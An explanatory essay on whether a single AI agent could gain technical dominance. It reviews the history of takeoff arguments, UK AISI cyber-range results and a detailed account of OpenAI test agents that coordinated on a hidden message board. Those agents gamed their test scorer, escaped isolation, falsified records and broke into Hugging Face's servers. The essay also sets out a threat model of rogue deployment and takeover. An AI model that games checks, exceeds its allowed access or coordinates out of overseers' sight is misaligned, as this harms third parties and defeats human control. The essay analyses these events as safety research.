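# Current AI capabilities and the prospect of one autonomous agent gaining technical dominance

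## The scenario of one dominant agent, and the gradual alternative

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a computer, a browser or a robot. The model reads the state of its task, chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes or someone stops it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell agents that write software, search for information and operate other programs. Some forecasters think a capable enough agent could reach technical dominance, meaning a technological lead so large that no other actor, human or AI, can resist its holder. Others expect people to hand over control gradually, without any system seizing it.

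The dominance scenario is really four claims:

- One system acts alone, without people or rival systems having to go along with it.
- That system is strong in hacking, engineering, biology and robotics all at once.
- It needs only days.
- It ends up dominant, and nobody can take the lead back.

The claims in this scenario are easy to separate, though people tend to argue about them together. An agent that broke into a bank overnight would be fast, but the break-in would not be evidence that it could run a laboratory. A system could also become dominant gradually, by out-inventing everyone else over twenty years.

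### How the scenario took shape

The oldest part of the scenario comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the resulting feedback an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and he favoured building one early because he thought human survival depended on it. Good contributed the idea that a single invention could determine everything after it. He gave no figure in days for the explosion, and his argument leaves open how the machine would gain control of anything physical.

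The idea that a single AI could take over quickly entered the scenario with a blog debate in late 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. In it, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view as being that a single computer could go "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to smart enough to take over the world.

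That wording is the critic's paraphrase. Yudkowsky did write at the time of weeks or hours, but he also wrote that his core argument did not depend on them. He measured time in computer steps, of which a two-gigahertz processor core performs about 10^15 in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. He considered that whole range a narrow window, so a two-year rise would fit his argument just as well. When Hanson objected that going from unimportant to world-beating in a week meant growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, Yudkowsky said this did not sound right either. He pictured some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by a steep rise. A later account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives his range as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

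Hanson argued that in the two-year version, if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The argument works only if the AI finishes before anyone both notices it and can act, which depends on how well people are watching as much as on how fast the AI is.

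Hanson's deeper objection was to the idea that a small team or a lone machine could get far ahead of everyone else. He imagined a firm, UberTool, that keeps its self-improving tools to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood the promise of such tools long before others did, but he still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that ideas leak, so rivals copy the leader. Yudkowsky thought that whether one competitor gets far ahead depends on how strongly its output feeds back into its own abilities. He suggested that an AI might keep its lead by taking over the internet's poorly defended computers and then defending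 them against other AIs. When the two debated again in 2011, he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the scenario.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, supplied much of the vocabulary for this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). His term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead sufficient to achieve complete world domination. It is a little wider than technical dominance, since money or allies could contribute to it. Bostrom also argued that the outcome depends on how quickly AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, one project will probably get there before any other has started, but over decades several projects will probably be close together. He listed the skills a system would want for a takeover, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research, which is why the scenario involves one system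 with abilities in so many fields.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the scenario into a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An invented company, Galvanic, runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 graphics chips for a night to work on hard problems in mathematics. Sable spends part of the night planning how to escape the company's control. Copies of it later escape, acquire money, manipulate people and bring about a pandemic, after which the survivors rely on AI and robots for more and more of their work. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one illustration and do not expect the details to come true. The story adds to the scenario an account of how the machine gets money, human labor and a laboratory. It also drops the claim that a takeover would take only days, since Sable makes its plans in a night but needs far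 longer to carry them out.

### What "single agent" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings. It can mean one run of a model, which is a single process with one memory of what it has done so far. It can mean many copies of one model, which share the same trained parameters but run separately. Or it can mean a collective of separately running agents that communicate and divide work, which newspapers usually call a swarm. Members of a collective may be copies of one model or come from different companies.

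Suppose that over a weekend, 300 runs of one company's model break into a hospital network, passing notes through a shared file. One run finds a password, another works out what it opens, and no single run could have done the whole job. Whether one agent acted alone depends on whether we count models or runs, since many runs took part but all were of the same model. If half the runs had belonged to a rival company's model, there would be no single model to count as the agent. The group would then count as one actor only if its members kept to a common goal when their instructions conflicted.

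The choice of what counts as one agent also affects how people could respond. An operator can end a single run by killing a process. Stopping many copies may require the company to withdraw the model everywhere, and even that fails if someone has stolen the parameters. To stop a mixed collective, defenders have to find its members. Hanson's "single computer" of 2008 was close to a single run, while Sable is many copies, so a modern case can match the Sable story without matching the 2008 claim.

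### The gradual alternative

In the rival forecast, companies, ministries and armed forces give agents the work of managers, clerks and officers because the agents are cheaper or faster and because competitors are doing the same. People may keep their titles while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that count, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment. No AI has to break out of anything, and the agents need much less capability because people hand them power that a single dominant agent would have to win from almost nothing. But the change takes years, which gives people time to notice mistakes, so anyone making this forecast has to explain why people would keep delegating after the warnings arrive. The two forecasts also need different evidence, since a fast break-in does not show much about whether managers will give up their authority, nor does competence at running a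 payroll office show much about whether an agent could defeat an army.

### The dispute in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Amodei had in mind the OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. He warned that a more capable version of these agents could seize computers across the internet, perhaps within six to twelve months.

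Eleven days later the Associated Press surveyed the best-known doomsday scenarios in a report that ABC News carried as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). It covers nuclear war, engineered disease, a runaway AI and a takeover of the internet. Little of this resembles one agent conquering the world in a week. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. For engineered disease, they pictured humans overseeing and carrying out the attack. The runaway AI comes closest. Its standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories because someone told it to make paper clips. The thought experiment is an argument about goals and does not specify how fast this would happen.

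In the survey, Amodei is the one who believes in the internet scenario. In Claims Journal's fuller copy, *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), he fears a botnet, a network of bots linked by malware, that could do billions of dollars of damage. That would be a serious disaster, but it would involve a collective acting in one field, and billions of dollars of damage is far from dominance. In 2024, a faulty software update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, but the firm did not gain control over anyone as a result.

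Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and that they help AI companies recruit a certain kind of person. The recruitment claim may be true, but it does not bear on whether the arguments are right. He made a more useful point in the agency's companion piece, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), where he blamed the Hugging Face attack on negligence.

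The same piece contains a disagreement that evidence could settle. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risks, described an agent that arranges to run on a cloud provider's hardware, where its developer can no longer switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the idea of models spreading between machines "completely unrealistic", because the best ones need massive data centres and few places can host them. This is a strong objection to a model that moves between home computers, but a weaker one to Aguirre's agent, which rents space in a data centre like any other customer. Even then, the shortage of suitable data centres limits how many copies could hide and where.

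Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the conduct of AI companies, conceded that month that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Real cases can help convey them.

### What to ask of each case

The most useful facts for judging which of the four claims a case supports are who set the goal, how many agents worked on it, how long they took, what people supplied, and what slowed or stopped the agents.

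The goal comes first because ability and motive are easy to confuse. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do". If he is right, those incidents are evidence of what agents can do when given a task, but much weaker evidence that they would adopt a project of their own. The number of agents matters for the reasons given in the hospital example. Human help needs a broad definition that includes a researcher picking the problem and an engineer leaving a test system badly secured, even unintentionally.

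An agent's running time and its time horizon are different measures that share the same units. Running time is how long the agent ran. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a time horizon of eight hours at 50 percent success completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though it might finish each one in ten minutes. The time horizon does not show that the model could work unattended for a month.

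Whether an agent's success in one field carries over to another often depends on the obstacles in the new field. Agents have an advantage on checkable tasks, whose results a computer can quickly mark right or wrong. An agent guessing a password, for example, can fail a thousand times in an afternoon and keep the attempt that works. Nobody can check a new drug or a company reorganisation that way. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* makes the related point that an AI's rise might take years or decades because the system may have to learn from real-world feedback that arrives only in real time. For example, an agent that thinks quickly still has to wait for cells to grow in a dish.

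## Hacking: one agent against a hardened test network

Hacking consists largely of checkable tasks, so an agent gets quick feedback. It is one of the more likely fields in which a single agent could do something alarming by itself within a few days.

The most informative test as of December 2026 comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest range in every run they completed.

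### The network and the task

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate parts of the network, for ordinary business, network management, and research and development. An intruder who controls one part does not automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and protective software watches for malicious activity.

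SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed its security design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route planted for models to find. Zero Energy has no planted route, so AISI could not be sure in advance that it could be solved.

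Each run started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account or password for it. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and gave them no other information.

### Twelve runs out of twelve

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 11 of 12, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

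The quickest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Some coverage compared the five hours with AISI's five months of work. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), from the news site Thesis9, points out that AISI spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

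Twelve successes in a row is good evidence that the model is consistent on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do this only about one time in twenty. But every run attacked the same network, so the count doesn't measure how often the model would succeed on a different one.

AISI also reported that both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. I think this finding matters more for the dominance scenario than the speed does, because an agent that can only repeat known attacks can't get past defenders who have already blocked them.

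One way for a model to qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" rating in cybersecurity is to be able to devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models.

### How far the result carries over to real targets

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. These safeguards would be a large obstacle for an ordinary criminal with a subscription. OpenAI reported that when testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long attack needs many such requests, although an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again.

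The absence of safeguards does not weaken the evidence of what the models can do. A thief who stole a model's parameters could remove its safeguards, and safeguards may not hold back imitators for long either. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) cites AISI reporting that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, and their users can remove the safeguards.

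The absence of defenders weakens the inference much more. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do lasting damage. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a competent team time to notice something. The result applies fairly well to a small firm where nobody reads the alerts, but poorly to a bank with analysts on duty all night.

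Another evaluation suggests that evading detection is a relative weakness. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent on evading detection, against 51 percent for the older model. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. This may differ from the 11 wins out of 11 on Zero Energy because the two organisations used different targets and Zero Energy was not as hard as it could have been. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.

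A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore evidence about spreading through a network from inside, but they don't test most of the work of getting in.

How much this matters depends on the target. Over the summer, models from several companies reached real systems during security tests, and Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means. The missing stage may therefore be easy against a careless organisation, but it could be the hardest part against one that exposes little to the internet. Nobody can quantify the difference until AISI runs the planned next version of its test,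 which will test the two starting points separately.

The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, real users or neglected old machines, so the models had less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit. The models had no internet access. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve it. That is reasonable for the models' technical skill, but defenders at a company could push the success rate lower.

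### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's earlier ranges were easier, but models struggled with them only months before. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten.

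Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. No model had solved it before May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version of Mythos Preview.

| Results published | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
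| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The counts cannot be read as a single trend, because the ranges differ and AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is. AISI has also not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. Still, the best model in April failed most of its attempts on a weak network with a planted route, and by November two models were succeeding in every completed run on a stronger network with no planted route. The Mythos results also show that a model can improve noticeably between versions with the same name.

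The trend is similar for industrial systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests in an isolated laboratory that the consulting firm Booz Allen reported in October. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case they went from a foothold at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Hacking can therefore let an agent act in the physical world, though with a company's existing equipment rather than its own.

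### How fast cyber time horizons double

Because there are so few ranges, AISI measures the pace of progress on a larger set of short, self-contained tasks. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times and a model's success rates to calculate the model's time horizon at 80 percent success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

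AISI fits an exponential curve through the results of the best models at each date. A time horizon that starts at H and doubles every d months reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t months. AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the older rate and about 94 minutes at the newer one.

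The February figure does not depend heavily on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the rate that the research organisation METR finds for software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Part of the difficulty is that AISI has too few hard tasks. Its longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit, so the published horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

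Fast doubling alone does not put one system far ahead of the others. If open-weight models are four to six months behind and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the leader can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as its followers can. That lead is useful for breaking into networks, but the single computer in Hanson's scenario would need a far larger one to keep everyone else from resisting it.

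### Are the cyber results exaggerated?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it gave selected companies early access to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics had good reason to doubt the danger in the spring, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber tests and its release brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June.

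Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some of these comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview and that others had used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score. On Epoch's combined index of about fifteen cyber tests, the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The jump looks real, but the intervals are wide, so its size is quite uncertain.

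The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

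The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, whose code people and AI tools had already checked extensively. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI accepted this but still concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, partly because it was better at judging which flaws were serious and generally raised fewer false alarms.

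Zero Energy answers some of this doubt, since its models had to both find and use a way through the network. It does not fully answer the curl objection, because the curl code had been through years of scrutiny, while the network's design had been reviewed by experts but never tried by an attacker. An agent may do much better on a new target than on one that many others have already searched for weaknesses.

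In its assessment of 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warns against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But KBY Technologies reports that the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. It adds that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, though this helps only if they respond in time.

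Evidence from actual attacks has weakened the sceptics' case slightly since the summer. In September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but experts had seen no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new. Some of the increase may come from criminals using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so the increase is not a direct measure of additional harm.

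In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), experts argue that familiar security measures can largely control the danger. The NCSC also recommends such measures, including taking unnecessary systems off the internet and installing fixes within hours. It is less clear whether organisations will act quickly enough. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will favour attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. However, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Each fix that organisations install removes an opening that an agent might have used.

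## Hacking: the intrusion at Hugging Face by hundreds of agents

Zero Energy was a simulation, so the models never faced a company that could defend itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it.

The two fullest accounts, both published on 26 August, are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public details from their text. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, far too much for three people to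 read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading.

### An impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in this way. OpenAI did not mean to set impossible tasks, but it later identified 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

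About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

Warning signs preceded the intrusion. Since May, agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software service. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity from an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy traffic from agents crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident responders had not realised that the agents were messaging one another.

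### From 7 to 21 July

The new round had tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July some of them made contact again. Late that evening (times here are UTC), an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas in a place other agents could find. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this new board.

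Within about four hours, the agents had a cheat that produced the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect a second check, in which an AI would read the record of their work to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, most of what they did over the next five days was an attempt to get past the check they expected.

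On 9 July the agents split into research projects and gained wider access to the internet. Over the following days, agents got out of their isolated test environment. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain records that agents had falsified, but the investigators found only small trials of falsification and no case of an agent erasing the record of what it had already done.

Hugging Face was a sideline at first. Some agents thought it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On the morning of 10 July, one of these agents found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them to the board.

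Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to extract internal data from one of the company's servers. Agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Just after 16:00, an agent ran its own commands on a production server (one that handles the company's live service). By OpenAI's count, agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers. They also took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines run as one system) and downloaded four private code repositories.

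At about 01:30 on 12 July, most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. The rest carried on for another day and were still copying Hugging Face's source code shortly after midnight on the 13th. Hugging Face locked them out later that day.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, but did not know by whom. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not suspect its agents until after 19 July, when its monitoring raised an alarm about something else. Agents running on a different internal model had found access keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to take over a cluster inside OpenAI. By investigating this, OpenAI connected the earlier agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. It said so publicly on 21 July, almost two weeks after the first message on the board.

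### How the agents divided the work

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

One agent did much of the organising. This agent, which had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, introduced itself on the board on 9 July, and PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. But it had little to do with the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated, including the one that had first run commands on a production server.

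The agents also developed rules. Shared resources had owners, and agents could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. In one case, an owner went silent while a file it looked after was missing. Another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put in its own copy. The owner thanked it when it returned. In another case, an agent gave the others 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to hold off.

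As part of the division of labour, some agents risked failing their own test to help the group. Certain facts about the scorer became visible only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so the agent could arrange for the board to receive them but could not use them itself. Other experiments could crash the agent that tried them. One agent volunteered for such an experiment and never reported back, and the others warned against repeating it.

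To find volunteers, the coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. They also pressured agents that considered themselves disqualified because they had already seen the answer. One of these, which had a large budget left, hesitated before concluding "Sacrifice rational." But the agent that had invented the scorer experiments backed out of its own experiment, because it judged the risk to its test greater than the value of what the others would learn. Most volunteers seem to have thought they had little to lose, so volunteering took fairly little altruism.

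### Could one agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level" probably could not have reached alone. The agents rebuilt many of the impossible test programs to make them solvable, built shared tools, and learned part of the command that ran the scorer. The last of these is the most convincing example, because a lone agent, however capable, cannot learn from an experiment that ends with its own shutdown.

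The evidence for the other milestones is weaker. Nobody has tested one agent on the same problems with the group's combined budget, and outsiders can't run that test because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the research model. The investigators also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

The finding is also more about the research into the scorer than about the break-in. Only a few agents made the discoveries that gave access to Hugging Face. One found both the credentials and the first flaw, and another got the first commands to run. OpenAI's report goes further and attributes the main chain of the intrusion to a single instance of the research model. Using hundreds of agents probably made the attack faster and broader, but a handful might have been enough to get in, and after Zero Energy it would not be surprising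 if a single agent could do it.

The incident is weak evidence that a single run of a model could do all of this, because different runs found the way in, spread through the servers and organised the research. Even the main coordinator began with another agent's notes.

The case for treating many copies of one model as a single agent is much better. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that copies given the same kind of prompt think so alike that "it's like one guy, really". The transcripts partly support him. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. But one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and others prioritized their own test.

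The agents also acted as a collective, but it is unclear how strong their cooperation was. They had separate tasks and a common obstacle, so a cheat that helped one would usually help the rest, which made cooperation easy. The incident does not show what the group would have done if one agent could pass only by making another fail.

### What the agents wanted, and what stopped them

The agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely. OpenAI's report describes the agents more simply as trying to find the answers online. The investigators' account fits the facts better, because the agents had a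 way to produce the answers more than a day before any of them found the credentials.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely changed what they did. In one odd exception, an agent taking part in the mass break-in wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and it sought the board's consent. Another agent taking part in the break-in vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

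The agents failed to achieve their own goal. They found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer, and by 13 July they had not replaced the real programs with their solvable ones. Many probably never submitted the answer that would have passed, because their runs ended first.

It is still unclear why those runs ended. The agents' reasoning showed no sign that they expected to run out of budget then, so Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended the runs, though there is no indication that anyone did so to stop the attack. Hugging Face's defenders ended the rest with some effort. According to Patel, the company's report describes programs that restarted themselves across 11 machines, which forced the company to wipe and rebuild a core cluster.

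A mass shutdown like this one is a good way to stop many copies at once, but it removes only the running agents. A week later, the keys they had left behind still worked for a model that had not taken part in the original attack.

### Was this more than half way to takeover?

Two days after the joint investigation appeared, Cotra published her own, much more alarming interpretation. According to the newsletter Platformer, she thinks the agents got "more than 50% of the way" to an outright takeover by AI. She expects such agents to take over the AI company first.

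Her argument, which she expanded on the podcast, starts from how quickly the misbehaviour grew. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent spending a few minutes editing the tests for its own code. In July, more than a thousand agents worked for days on projects that might have needed weeks. They also collected credentials, better internet access and other things useful for almost any purpose, often without a clear idea of how these would help with the test.

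Cotra finds it reassuring that the agents paid hardly any attention to people. They might disguise what they were doing when a person was directly in their way, but they did not plan around human reactions. She suspects this was luck. The agents had read about an automated scorer, so they tried to fool it. If the paper had described human reviewers, she thinks the agents might have put the same effort into fooling humans, and this would not obviously have required a more capable model.

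She then describes how a takeover could follow. She thinks that within about six months agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning copies that run on its computers without authorisation or monitoring. These copies could recruit each new model the company trains, or tamper with its training data. Meanwhile, the company would hand more and more of its research to AI, and governments and armed forces would come to depend on the same systems.

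Cotra's takeover is very different from Hanson's single computer that takes over the world in a few days. It involves a collective and several generations of models, and for much of its course it relies on people willingly handing over work. It has much in common with the gradual forecast, except that it ends in a seizure of power.

The "50%" is hard to evaluate because it is a share of a distance nobody has measured, not a probability. The remaining steps include staying hidden for months, shaping the next model's training and gaining control of physical force. The July agents attempted none of these, so their success at breaking into servers is weak evidence of how hard the rest would be. Cotra's six-month forecast also covers only the first step.

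OpenAI's report describes the incident as an outlier caused by impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages that drew other agents in. In OpenAI's early experiments, models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is a good reason not to expect a customer's coding assistant to do the same. It is less reassuring about the danger Cotra describes, which begins inside AI companies, where research models often run without those protections.

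The intrusion also has too many related cases to be quite an "outlier". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists several. In one, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June and used it as a message board. OpenAI has also confirmed an earlier attack on the software service RubyGems, although it described what the agents did there as "benign tasks". Its own review found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch during one of the research model's training runs.

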